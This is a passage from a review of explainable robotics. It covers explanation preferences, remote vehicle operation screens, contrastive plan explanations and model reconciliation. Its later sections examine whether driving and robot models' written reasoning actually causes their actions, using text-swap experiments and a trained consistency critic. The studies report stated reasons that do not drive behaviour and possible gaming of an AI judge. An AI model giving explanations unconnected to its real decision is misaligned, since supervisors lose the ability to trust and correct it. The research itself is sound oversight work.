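People seem to want the one fact that explains the surprise. Wang and colleagues also asked their participants to rate six explanations of each action from 1 to 5. Explanations that named only the action scored about 1.5, and those that named only the overall goal scored about 1.6. The best, at 4.38, gave the circumstances that mattered to the decision, for example that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. Adding an unnecessary action lowered the score to 4.06. Long lists of the robot's beliefs scored 3.88, and long lists of its intentions scored 3.34. The delivery robot's supervisor would probably prefer "bed across the main corridor" to "delivering samples" or to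 everything the robot believes about the building. These ratings don't measure faithfulness, though, so the false sentence about the bed might score just as well.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* provides the most direct comparison of different amounts of information while a robot moves. Twelve people held the harness of a four-legged robot guide dog as it led them along a hallway with chairs and pedestrians. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model produced short spoken messages such as "Clear path ahead. Chair left 1.7m away." Each person walked two routes with each of three versions.

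| Version | Information behind the messages | Interval between messages | Mean satisfaction, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | Obstacles in the latest camera frame | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Middle | The same, plus the planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Most | Obstacles in the last four frames, plus the planned route | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

The middle version had the highest average, but the evidence only partly supports calling it the best. After correction for multiple comparisons, people were significantly more satisfied with it than with the richest version (p = 0.038), but not significantly more than with the sparsest. They found it more useful than the richest version and more complete than the sparsest, though it did not score significantly above both on any single item in the reported comparisons. It also scored higher than the richest version on trust (3.81 against 3.49), and that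 difference was not significant after correction.

The richest version also spoke about 30 times a minute instead of 20, so people may have disliked how often it spoke rather than the extra information. The two visually impaired participants did not report the overload that sighted participants did, possibly because they needed the updates more. Two people are too few to support a conclusion, but their responses are a reason to run a larger study with blind people, the robot's intended users.

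Those two participants also liked how definite the robot sounded, and one said it "wasn't guessing". But both versions with route information sometimes announced turns that did not exist. Across the study, satisfaction with the explanations and trust in the robot correlated at 0.95, which is worrying if people can be satisfied with confident mistakes. The robot's object detector also missed walls and support beams, and some participants had minor collisions with them. The study compared the versions by questionnaire, so it can't show which messages would have made these collisions less likely.

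There is less evidence about performance, and it doesn't point to one best amount of explanation. In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà tested automatically generated explanations outside the laboratory. The explanations helped people predict the robot's behavior, but adding counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened in other circumstances) may have offset the gain. In Kumar, Keidar and Edan's telepresence study, students steered best with the most detailed messages when they had no time limit. More detail may help people who have time to use it, even if a busy supervisor would find it annoying.

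### Before or after the manoeuvre

Designers who choose explanations by drivers' preference alone may reject the safest one. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo et al., 2015) describes a driving-simulator study that compared messages about what a car was doing ("how"), such as braking, with messages about the reason ("why"), such as an obstacle ahead. Drivers preferred the "why" message and drove better with it than with the "how" message. They drove most safely with both, but the combination also gave them more negative feelings.

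*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du and colleagues, 2019) found that people trusted an automated car more, and preferred it, when it explained a manoeuvre beforehand rather than afterwards. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) found a similar preference for warnings before a robot fails, which people rated as more timely and understandable than explanations after the failure.

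The practical case for explaining early is stronger than these ratings suggest. A supervisor can use "turning left because of a bed" to stop the delivery robot only if the message arrives before the turn. A later explanation can still help with diagnosis. But explaining early can mislead, because the robot may change its plan a second later. Higher trust alone doesn't show that either timing is better.

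### Joining an unfamiliar scene

Remote operators of automated vehicles, by contrast, may not have seen what led up to the call. The vehicle has typically stopped or is coming to a safe stop, and an operator who was doing other work has to understand the scene from a screen.

What supervisors need depends on the kind of help they give. Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish two kinds by what the vehicle does with the operator's input. In remote assistance, the input feeds into the vehicle's perception or planning, and the vehicle still does the driving, as it did after the one-word answer about the school bus in Austin. In remote driving, the input goes directly to the controllers or to the steering, brakes and throttle. The distinction doesn't depend on the operator's equipment. If a vehicle interpreted a turn of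 a remote steering wheel only as a sign that the shape ahead is a real obstacle, that would still be remote assistance.

Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues asked nine teleoperation experts what an operator's screen should show at each stage of a session (*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, 2025). The experts rated 57 items as irrelevant (0), nice to have (1) or necessary (2). For remote assistance, the camera picture, the vehicle's speed and an indication of who was in control all scored 2.00 while the operator was helping. The map and the vehicle's predicted path scored 1.75. An explanation from the AI scored 0.50 at every stage. For remote driving, it scored 1.40 when the operator was taking over, but dropped to 0.60 once they were driving.

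Operators may still need reasons, since only four experts rated the items for remote assistance and five for remote driving, and the question was about what should stay on the screen permanently. An operator might want a reason for three seconds on joining but not after that, which would fit the higher score at takeover. The experts also rated highlighted obstacles 1.50 for remote assistance. Together with the predicted path, these show, without a sentence of explanation, what the vehicle has detected and what it will do.

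Wolf and colleagues then built a remote-assistance screen from the items that averaged at least 1, which excluded explanations. Thirty-six people used it to guide a car through photographs of a neighbourhood by clicking on the road. They took 76.7 seconds on average with a display that stayed the same, and 64.8 seconds with one that showed less while the car drove itself. These times measure performance, but everyone used the unchanging display first and then repeated the same scenario, so they may have got faster with practice. A third of the participants noticed no difference between the displays, and misclicks rose from 10 with the first to 14 with the second.

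These participants also had different priorities from the experts. They rated network quality 0.92, compared with the experts' 1.50, and the type of remote control in use 1.28, compared with 2.00. Wolf and colleagues suggest that this may be because the clicking task didn't require this information. If so, surveys of people who have never supervised a robot, including the household dataset, could easily miss information that supervisors need when something goes wrong.

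Experienced operators had more specific requests in *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025), in which 14 experts tried a remote-assistance prototype with scenarios including a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road. The screen marked the reason for the call, for instance by circling the police cars in red, and suggested commands such as "Bypass from Left". One participant valued the traffic signs because an operator is "landing" in the scene from nowhere. Several wanted to look in all directions or explore the map. Others asked how a new route would change the arrival time, or how far the car would move if they told it to progress slowly. Three said the video was so absorbing that operators might miss warnings at the edge of the screen.

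The prototype's design assumes that the vehicle can usually identify why it is stuck. When it can't, the operator has to work out the reason for the call and choose from the full list of commands. A wrong diagnosis could be worse than none, because a red circle around the wrong object would draw the operator's attention away from the real problem. Tener and Lanir did not test this. Their participants clicked through still images, so they could not judge other vehicles' speed, and the study collected comments and ratings rather than measuring how well people resolved the scenes. On a scale from 1 to 7 where lower is better, participants rated information quality 3.46, somewhat worse than the benchmark of 3.02 from earlier studies of other systems.

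The questions about arrival times and distances concern the effects of the operator's command, which an explanation of why the vehicle stopped does not cover. Shi and colleagues describe a case where this omission matters for safety. If a remote assistant tells a vehicle that an area is drivable, the vehicle may ignore an object it had previously detected there. It may then be operating outside the conditions it was designed for and be unable to avoid collisions reliably, so Shi and colleagues hold that the assistant must keep watching. An assistant who knows only that the car stopped for an "unidentified object" may answer correctly and turn to the next vehicle without realising that the car may now ignore that object.

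## Explaining a plan by comparing it with what the supervisor expected

A supervisor who asks why the delivery robot is waiting for the lift often has another route in mind. A contrastive explanation gives the reason the agent did one thing rather than that alternative, which researchers call the foil. It can be short because it leaves out everything the two options have in common.

In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) describes a software agent that fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six goals, beliefs and preferences, including the belief that a colleague with coffee in their office is out. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" contains only two, that the agent has a card and that it prefers to use its own. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred contrastive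 answers and trusted the system more after reading them. Full explanations were sometimes worse than no explanation. The reported gain in understanding was in how well people felt they understood.

### Planning again with the alternative

A robot that plans explicitly has a model of its surroundings and of what each action requires, what it changes, and how much time or other resources it uses. Its planner searches this model for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Suppose the delivery robot would take 40 seconds by the direct corridor, 65 by the lift and 80 by the ramp. A door across the corridor is closed and the robot can't open it, so it plans to take the lift.

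If the supervisor asks "why the lift and not the ramp?", the software plans again with the constraint that the robot must use the ramp. The new plan takes 80 seconds, so the software reports that the ramp would take 15 seconds longer. If the supervisor asks about the corridor instead, no plan can use it, so the software reports the rule that such a plan would break, which is that the robot can't go through a closed door.

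*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) develops this method for plans that involve time and quantities. The method changes only the model, so the same planner produces both the original plan and the alternative. The user can then question the alternative, adding one constraint after another. The comparison shows what follows from the robot's model but doesn't describe how the planner searched.

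Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions about them. They classed 90% as contrastive, whereas only about one in ten questions in the household-robot dataset was a "why" question. One reason for the gap is that these participants knew the rules of the plans they were questioning. Another is that the researchers counted generously, including 75 questions that only asked why an action was in the plan, on the assumption that the alternative was leaving it out. These participants probably resemble a supervisor approving a route in advance more than one watching a robot at work.

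Asking about an alternative can also reveal that the robot's plan was not the best one. Planners often stop at a good plan because finding the best would take too long, so the correct answer to "why A and not B?" may be that the planner hadn't found B. In one logistics problem, a randomly generated question led the planner to a plan about a third shorter than the original (171 time units instead of 256).

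This kind of explanation takes time to generate and to use. Across 840 generated questions, the median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem, but about one question in ten went unanswered within the time limit, usually three minutes. Krarup and colleagues also asked 20 volunteers to question a small plan in which two warehouse robots moved two pallets. The ten who saw the differences between plans highlighted spent 24 minutes on average, and the ten who saw the plans side by side without highlighting spent 21. Highlighting raised median satisfaction from 3 to 4 out of 5, but the study did not test whether anyone understood the plan better. A supervisor could use this method before a trip or in a debriefing, but is unlikely to have time for it in the five seconds before a robot reaches a door.

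### Comparing movements

A motion planner computes how a robot's body or arm should move. It looks for a trajectory, a series of positions over time, that keeps a cost function low and satisfies constraints such as avoiding collisions. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) built two motion planners that generate explanations of their own plans and tried them on a simulated Toyota robot.

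Their optimisation-based planner starts from a rough guess at the trajectory and improves it. To ask a contrastive question, the user draws the trajectory they expected by setting a few positions along it. If that trajectory breaks a constraint, the software finds a nearby one that doesn't and prompts the user to confirm it. It then compares the cost of this trajectory with the cost of the robot's original one. In the example, the user wanted to know why the arm didn't approach a handle from the front, but the trajectory they drew made the robot bump into an object behind it. The software found a similar movement without the collision and reported that the original trajectory had a lower cost. If the new one had cost less, the explanation would have been that the planner needed a better starting guess.

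The sampling-based planner tries many possible movements and keeps improving its best trajectory until time runs out. When a user asks why the robot didn't go round the left side of a table, the software runs the planner again with a longer time limit and stops once the trajectory comes close to the one the user expected. In this example, the planner had found a different route in its original 10 seconds and would have found the left-hand route in 30.

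The optimisation-based planner can also explain why it found no trajectory. When the robot couldn't reach a water tap, the software tried again with different combinations of constraints removed. It reported that the task would be possible if the limit on how far the robot moved at each step were removed and the target were moved by 15 centimetres.

Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 roboticists with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Median satisfaction was 6 out of 7 for each explanation, compared with 4 for their usual planners' explanations of failure. The comparison is weak because the roboticists rated prepared examples against their general impression of other tools. They also did not have to predict a movement or fix anything.

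Their comments are more informative. Three said that the time-limit explanation should also include the reason the other route took longer to find, such as a narrow passage. A developer who can change the limit can act on "The planner needed 30 seconds", but a hospital supervisor would learn little from it about the building.

*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) translates the comparison into nautical terms for ship's officers. Its collision-avoidance system adds up seven penalties for each possible manoeuvre, including those for collision risk, breaking the rules of the sea and changing speed. The system finds the penalty that the proposed manoeuvre reduces most compared with the alternative, then reports the difference as something an officer can picture, such as how close the ship would come to another vessel.

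Four experienced officers used the system to accept or decline manoeuvres in recorded traffic scenes. They found the explanations useful for understanding the system, especially in scenes with several ships, but said that reading them added to the workload. They were unsure whether the explanations gave them enough information to decide. In one busy scene, three of the four declined the manoeuvre because they wanted to talk to the other ships and then choose a manoeuvre that breaks a rule. They couldn't judge that option from the comparison, because none of the seven costs covered an agreement reached by radio.

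### Mentioning only the closed door

So far the supervisor has had to name an alternative. A robot could instead work out why its plan might look odd and correct that misunderstanding. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, start from the idea that a plan surprises people when their model of the task differs from the robot's. Model reconciliation means finding the smallest set of changes to the human's model under which the robot's plan is optimal. If H is the human's model, π the robot's plan and E a set of changes, E is a complete explanation when

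C(π, H + E) = C*(H + E)

The left side is the plan's cost in the updated model, and the right side is the cost of the best plan in that model. Every change in E must bring the human's model closer to the robot's, so the robot may not make up a fact to justify its plan.

In the delivery case, the supervisor doesn't know that the corridor door is closed, that the ramp is wet or that a charger has moved, so they expect the robot to take the corridor.

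| What the robot tells the supervisor | Best route in the supervisor's updated model | Is the lift route now optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Corridor, 40 s | No |
| The charger has moved | Corridor, 40 s | No |
| The ramp is wet | Corridor, 40 s | No |
| The corridor door is closed | Lift, 65 s | Yes |

The robot only needs to say that the door is closed. The water on the ramp doesn't matter because the ramp was slower than the lift even when dry, and the charger doesn't affect this trip. If the ramp took 50 seconds when dry, the robot would have to mention both the door and the water, since a supervisor who knew only about the door would expect the robot to use the ramp.

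Some minimal explanations stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives. The tucking action does both, but the user knows neither requirement. "I have to tuck my arm before moving" is enough to justify the plan. If the user later learns that the torso must also be down, the plan seems to lack a step, because they don't know that tucking lowers the torso. An explanation is monotonic if it still works after the user learns any of the remaining differences between their model and the robot's. Here, a monotonic explanation needs two facts, that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it. In the delivery case, the sentence about the door is already monotonic, because the lift stays the best route whatever the supervisor learns about the ramp or the charger.

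How much a minimal explanation leaves out depends on the task. In two of three test domains, the two models differed in ten ways and a minimal explanation contained one to three of those differences. In the third, it contained at least four of the five differences. Searching for a minimal explanation can be slow. As the number of differences in a block-stacking domain rose from three to ten, the search time rose from 2 to 48 seconds on the easiest problem and from 18 seconds to almost two hours on the hardest.

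*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up with the same main title, tested the idea with people. In one experiment, 22 people played a search-and-rescue robot and justified its routes to a teammate with an outdated map by marking changes on that map. Most of those not told to be brief marked every difference. When asked to use as little information as possible, most gave minimal explanations. So people can produce the shortest explanation, but they don't necessarily think of it as the natural one.

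In the other experiment, 27 people played the robot's commander and judged whether its routes were the best available or merely workable. They could give up a few points to see an explanation in the form of map changes. Those who did so usually judged the route correctly, and most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. However, every participant had access to explanations, and none of the routes was impossible, although participants had been warned of a large penalty for accepting an impossible one. The experiment shows that people can use map changes to judge a route, but it did not test whether explanations help them reject an impossible one.

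The robot can also avoid explaining by choosing the plan that people expect. In this experiment, such plans had an average cost of 16 units, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best plans, which needed about two and a half map changes to explain. A compromise came to 8.5 units and needed one change. The delivery robot can't choose the plan its supervisor expects, because that plan goes through a closed door.

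### Guessing what the supervisor believes

The original method assumes that the robot knows the human's model. In practice, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), the robot has only the version of the problem that it believes the user has in mind. If the delivery robot wrongly assumes that the supervisor has seen a notice about the door, the lift route already looks optimal in the assumed model. The smallest explanation is then none at all, so the robot stays silent while the supervisor wonders what it is doing.

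One remedy is to find an explanation that works for a whole range of models the person might have, an approach that Krarup and colleagues attribute to Sreedharan. This is safer but can make the explanation longer. Another is to let the person ask questions. Krarup and colleagues' own method doesn't require a model of the user's beliefs, only that user and planner have the same names for actions and objects. The two approaches work well together because the robot could offer "corridor door closed" and still answer "why not the ramp?" if its guess was wrong. For motion planning, Brandão and colleagues think model reconciliation may be hard to use, because it is difficult to know which shapes or constraints a user has overlooked.

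Even if the robot correctly guesses what someone believes, that person may not be able to work out the best plan. The 2017 algorithms assume that the human plans as well as the robot. In the 2018 experiment, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their own map. A supervisor's planning ability hardly matters with three hospital routes, but with dozens of junctions they may need the comparison of costs even if they have all the robot's information.

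### When the robot's model is wrong

Suppose the door is open but the robot's map shows it as closed. Because model reconciliation changes the human's model to match the robot's, the software would replace the supervisor's correct belief with the robot's false one. The explanation "Corridor door closed" would be false but faithful, since the robot's belief did cause the detour. The earlier sentence about the bed was true but unfaithful. A supervisor with a corridor camera could catch the error about the door. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might respond by correcting the robot's model, but their method doesn't cover this step.

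The robot may also plan with the wrong priorities even when its facts are right. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested whether people could notice such a mismatch. Ninety-nine people recruited online each judged three routes for a delivery robot that had to balance travel time, collisions and intrusion into private areas. The researchers gave each person prices for all three and asked whether the robot's route was the best at those prices. In half of the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities.

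All participants saw the robot's route and its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. Half also saw up to three alternative routes and what the robot would gain and lose by taking each, such as saving five minutes but adding 0.4 expected collisions. Their odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high as the other half's (95% confidence interval 2.03 to 7.12).

From Sukkerd and colleagues' regression, we can also estimate the two rates that matter for approval. For a typical person and question, explanations raised the hit rate from about 68% to 89% and the correct rejection rate from about 44% to 75%, which corresponds to a rise in sensitivity (d') from 0.3 to 1.9. The regression assumes that explanations multiply the odds of a correct judgment equally for good and bad routes, so how much each rate improved is less certain than the overall benefit.

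This is good evidence that a comparison can help people reject a plan as well as accept one. The comparison probably worked because it gave people the alternatives and their consequences, which they could then price for themselves. Conditions were favourable, though, because participants had exact prices and could use a calculator, and the robot's predictions about each route were correct. A supervisor who has to weigh a late blood sample against a disturbed patient has no exact price for either.

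*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a harder case in which the facts given to the planner were wrong. The system explains plans for several robots by comparing which robot does each task, in what order and how long it takes. Twenty-two people each reviewed plans for six scenarios in a simulated emergency with four vehicles and seven tasks. The specification (what each robot can do, how fast it moves and what each task requires) was correct in two scenarios and contained five errors in the other four.

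Participants first judged, without an explanation, whether the plan was sound. If they suspected an error, they could propose a different assignment, read an explanation and correct the specification. Eleven people received CE-MRS explanations, and eleven received tables from an earlier method called CMAoE.

| Measure | CE-MRS | CMAoE |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the specification before explanations | 77.3% | 69.7% |
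| Errors corrected | 62.7% | 29.5% |
| Unnecessary corrections, on average | 1.33 | 5.24 |
| Scenarios that ended with at least one error left | 75% | 100% |
| Correct judgements of the specification after explanations | 18.2% | 22.7% |

Even the scores before explanations are less impressive than they look, since calling every specification faulty would have scored 67%. CE-MRS then helped people correct about twice as many errors, probably because its explanations showed entries from the specification. For example, one explanation compared a dump truck's speed with an ambulance's, which it gave as 40 metres per second instead of 8. The tables showed only differences in time. If the specification made the proposed assignment impossible, the CMAoE group was told only that it couldn't run, so part of the advantage came from comparing an explanation with almost none.

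After making their corrections, people in both groups were usually wrong about whether the specification was now correct. Since most scenarios still contained errors, these people must mostly have believed they had fixed everything. A supervisor's satisfaction with a repaired plan is therefore a poor reason to approve it, and a separate check would be needed, such as a second person comparing each robot's listed abilities with the real machine. The fall from 77.3% to 18.2% doesn't prove that the explanations made people worse judges, because the second judgement was about a specification they had edited themselves, and no group worked without explanations.

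### Policies without a plan to compare

Many newer robots learn a policy, which maps what the robot senses directly to actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA), for example, is a neural network that turns camera images and language into actions. Such a robot may have no list of routes with a score for each, so nobody can add "use the ramp" as a constraint and plan again. An engineer could force the robot to take the ramp in a simulation, but that would only show what happens on the ramp and wouldn't explain why the policy avoided it.

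According to Krarup and colleagues, Madumal and others have tried to approximate the missing comparison for agents that learn by trial and error. Their method learns an approximate model of causes and effects, simulates the alternative action and reports how its consequences differ from those of the action taken. Krarup and colleagues object that this kind of answer tends to justify the action by showing that it contributes to the goal, without explaining why the agent chose it over something else.

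Another approach, which Sukkerd and colleagues mention, splits the reward that the agent learns from into meaningful parts, such as time and collisions. The software can then report that the agent expected turning left to be slower but safer than going straight on. This explanation is closer to how the agent actually chose, because the agent uses those expectations to select actions. But designers have to separate the parts of the reward in advance, and an expectation of fewer collisions doesn't show which object the agent was avoiding.

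A robot can also say what it is unsure about instead of justifying its choice. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm that has learned a reward names a feature it is uncertain about, such as a nearby person or a laptop, and asks for a demonstration. This gives the person something specific to correct without requiring a second plan to compare.

An approximation can correctly predict the consequences of an action without identifying why the policy chose it. For example, it may correctly predict that the corridor would have been slower for the delivery robot, even though the policy turned because of a reflection on the floor. The text a VLA writes about its own reasons can be wrong in the same way.

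## Whether a robot model's written reasoning accounts for its action

Some VLAs write their reasoning before they act. If such a model drove the delivery robot, it might write "Turn left because a bed blocks the corridor" and then turn left. The robot might have turned left even if it had written something else, but the supervisor would naturally take the sentence as the reason for the turn.

Most of the evidence comes from driving models, several of which researchers can download and run. A driving model's action is a path, which is a list of positions the car should reach over the next few seconds.

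### From picture to sentence to path

Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA with 10 billion parameters, appears in most of these studies. It first converts the camera pictures and the car's recent movement into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Its language model then writes a sentence piece by piece, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck". Each piece depends on the pictures and the words already written. An action decoder then produces a path for the next 6.4 seconds by starting from random noise and refining it. According to *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the decoder uses both the vectors from the pictures and those the language model stored while writing.

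Other models connect text and action differently. AutoVLA produces its path in the same stream as its sentences, using special tokens that each stand for a small movement. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, then compresses the result into one vector that guides a separate planner. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot-arm model that alternates between writing and moving. In each round, it writes the whole plan, the finished steps and the next step. It then moves until it produces a marker that starts a new round of writing, so one line of text can cover many movements.

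Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, describe such models with one equation:

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) × π(z | o)

Here o is what the robot observes, z is the text and a is the action. The last factor is the probability of the text given the observation. The factor before it is the probability of the action given both the text and the observation. The observation can therefore affect the action directly as well as through the text. If the decoder relies mostly on the direct route, changing the text will hardly change the action.

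Ordinary training does little to make the decoder use the text. In *Commit2Drive*, Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) explain that recorded driving contains only one decision for each scene, and that the scene determines it. If the human driver always brakes at red lights, a model can copy the braking perfectly from the image of the light, without using the words "stop for the red light".

The robot needs some direct access to the pictures. "Turn left" does not include the width of the side passage, so the robot has to see the door frame to avoid hitting it. The sentence can still explain the turn if it determines both things it states, that the robot goes left and that it does so because of the bed.

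### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves performance. Reasoning can be one without the other. For example, learning to write about pedestrians might make a model better at detecting them, even if what it writes on a particular trip doesn't affect its braking.

Reasoning can help a robot model act even when there is no text to read. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) built a robot model whose intermediate "thoughts" are vectors that it never turns into words, described in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*. On a benchmark that varies objects, positions, instructions and goals, its average success rate was 64.0%, compared with 58.0% for π0.5, a strong model without such thoughts. They argue that text is too coarse for controlling movement, because a step such as "complete subtask 1" stays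 the same through many movements and gives little guidance on which one to make now. If other developers follow this approach, supervisors will have no written reasoning to read.

Foutter and colleagues tested whether better driving comes with better text. They compared versions of Alpamayo from before and after a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed and whether each fitted the picture. They also measured which version's path stayed closer to the human driver's. Reinforcement learning improved sideways accuracy most reliably where it also improved the text, but it often improved the path where the text stayed the same or got worse.

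So a developer can't assume that a model's explanations have improved just because its driving has. The comparison is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because nobody changed a text to see whether the path would change too. The six groups are also small, averaging only about 33 of the 200 scenes each.

### A consistency test with five pairs

The model that Foutter and colleagues trained writes its reasoning in three steps. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies a manoeuvre (z₂) and states a decision (z₃), such as "yield" or "turn right". Then it produces the path. Their strictest standard is mechanistic faithfulness, which requires the written steps to carry the whole causal route from picture to action. Suppose an experimenter replaces step zₖ with a different one, zₖ′. The model is mechanistically faithful if, for every such replacement,

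p(a | do(zₖ = zₖ′), o, earlier steps) = E[p(a | z₃)]

"Do" means that the experimenter sets the step instead of letting the model write it. The left side gives the probabilities of actions after the replacement. The right side averages over the later steps the model would write after zₖ′, and lets the action depend only on the final decision. The pictures do not appear on the right, so the equation requires that they influence the action only through the written steps. If the experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right even though the original picture led it to keep its lane.

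Taken literally, this standard is too strict for a real vehicle, because "turn right" doesn't contain the position of the kerb. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on a strong assumption and consider it impractical to optimise directly, since each check requires an experiment on the model. They therefore test whether the two steps in each of five pairs are consistent with each other.

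| Pair | What would count as consistent for the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Picture and scene description | The picture shows a bed across the corridor, as described |
| Scene description and justification | The bed is a reason to leave the corridor |
| Justification and decision | Leaving the corridor here means turning left |
| Decision and path | The planned path goes left |
| Justification and path | The path actually avoids the bed |

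A trace passes only if all five pairs are consistent. The last pair is needed because a path can fit the decision but not the reason. For example, if the robot writes that it will move slowly round the bed, decides "turn left" and then plans to turn at full speed, only the last pair fails.

A faithful trace has to pass the consistency check because each step produces the next. If the robot writes "turn left" but plans to go straight, something other than the text must have determined the path. The proof assumes that the judge of consistency is perfect and that each step follows sensibly from the one before. Without the second assumption, a faithful trace can fail. A robot might mistake a shadow for a bed, write "bed" and turn left because of what it wrote. The first pair, the shadow and the word "bed", would fail the check even though the text gives the real cause of the turn.

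Passing is not sufficient, because text and action can agree without one causing the other. Suppose there is a bed in the corridor, but the robot turns left because it turned left at that corner throughout its training. The language model describes the bed, the decoder produces the left turn, and all five pairs are consistent. Only an intervention, such as removing the bed or changing the sentence, would reveal that the stated reason did not cause the turn.

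Foutter and colleagues used the five pairs as a training signal. They used Gemini, Google's model, to label 40,000 examples, then trained a smaller model called Pinocchio to make the same judgements. They used Pinocchio as a critic to reward a driving model for consistent traces as well as accurate paths. The table shows results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, after training on scenes from the United States.

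| What training rewarded | Average path error | Traces that passed all five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond imitation | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Agreement with reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's judgements | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Compared with rewarding accurate paths alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points, while path error rose by about 4%. It helped most with matching the text to the path. The model trained on reference reasoning described the scene more accurately, with 76.9% of descriptions fitting the picture, against 69.2%.

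Gemini both labelled the critic's training data and judged the final results, so the driving model may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly. This is less of a concern because Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair. Even a perfect score would show only that the written reasoning is consistent with the action.

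The researchers also tested whether consistency helps in rare situations, using an image editor to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and acted accordingly in 7.6% of scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo 1.5. These counts are too small to show a real difference between the models, and both failed in more than 90% of scenes.

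### Changing the text and then the picture

Changing only the text is a direct way to test whether it matters. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models (AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo 1.5 and its predecessor Alpamayo R1) in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the text each model had written for a scene, then had the model produce a new path from the same pictures.

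Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the original one. The table gives these distances as percentages of how far blanking the cameras moved the path.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
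|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 14% | 19% | 18% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 4% | 10% | 1% |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | 1% | −1% | 4% |

The last three columns show the effect of changing the decision's meaning, for instance from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, changing the decision's meaning had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Both models seem to need something where the text goes, but its content matters much less.

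Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the text's meaning moved its path by 14% to 19% of the camera effect, while deleting the text moved it no more than paraphrasing did. Perhaps the decoder usually reaches the same path from the images alone, so the text makes a visible difference only when it contradicts them. Alpamayo R1 responded strongly to one kind of edit and hardly at all to the other two. The two models share an architecture, and Manalu and colleagues describe the difference between them as reinforcement learning, so this training may have strengthened the link between text and path.

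Manalu and colleagues conclude that the text is only weakly coupled to the driving. For Alpamayo 1.5, that is hard to judge by comparison with blanking the cameras. Blanking them removes the model's view of the road, so the path can end up almost anywhere, whereas switching from a nudge to the left to a nudge to the right should move a car only a metre or two. Rewriting the decision moved the end of the path 2.1 metres further than paraphrasing it did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. A more serious limitation is that these distances don't show whether the path moved in the direction the new text called for.

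Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the text changed the planned speed in the direction it implied. On an empty simulated road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with other sentences and measured how far it planned to travel in two seconds. A sentence about a pedestrian ahead reduced that distance by 0.35 metres, one about a car ahead reduced it by 0.39 metres, and one about accelerating increased it by 0.08 metres. When they kept inserting the sentence about a car, the vehicle had travelled 20 metres less after 5.9 seconds than it otherwise would have. Reinserting the model's own text changed nothing, so the method of insertion did not cause these effects.

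ORION also reacted to inserted text, but not to its meaning. A text that had preceded braking shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet ORION had scored better than Alpamayo 1.5 on ordinary agreement between text and action. ORION's planned speed matched its text at least 74% of the time in every scenario and at every distance, while Alpamayo's match rate fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car. The rate was that low partly because Alpamayo had already slowed to a crawl while its text still called for slowing down.

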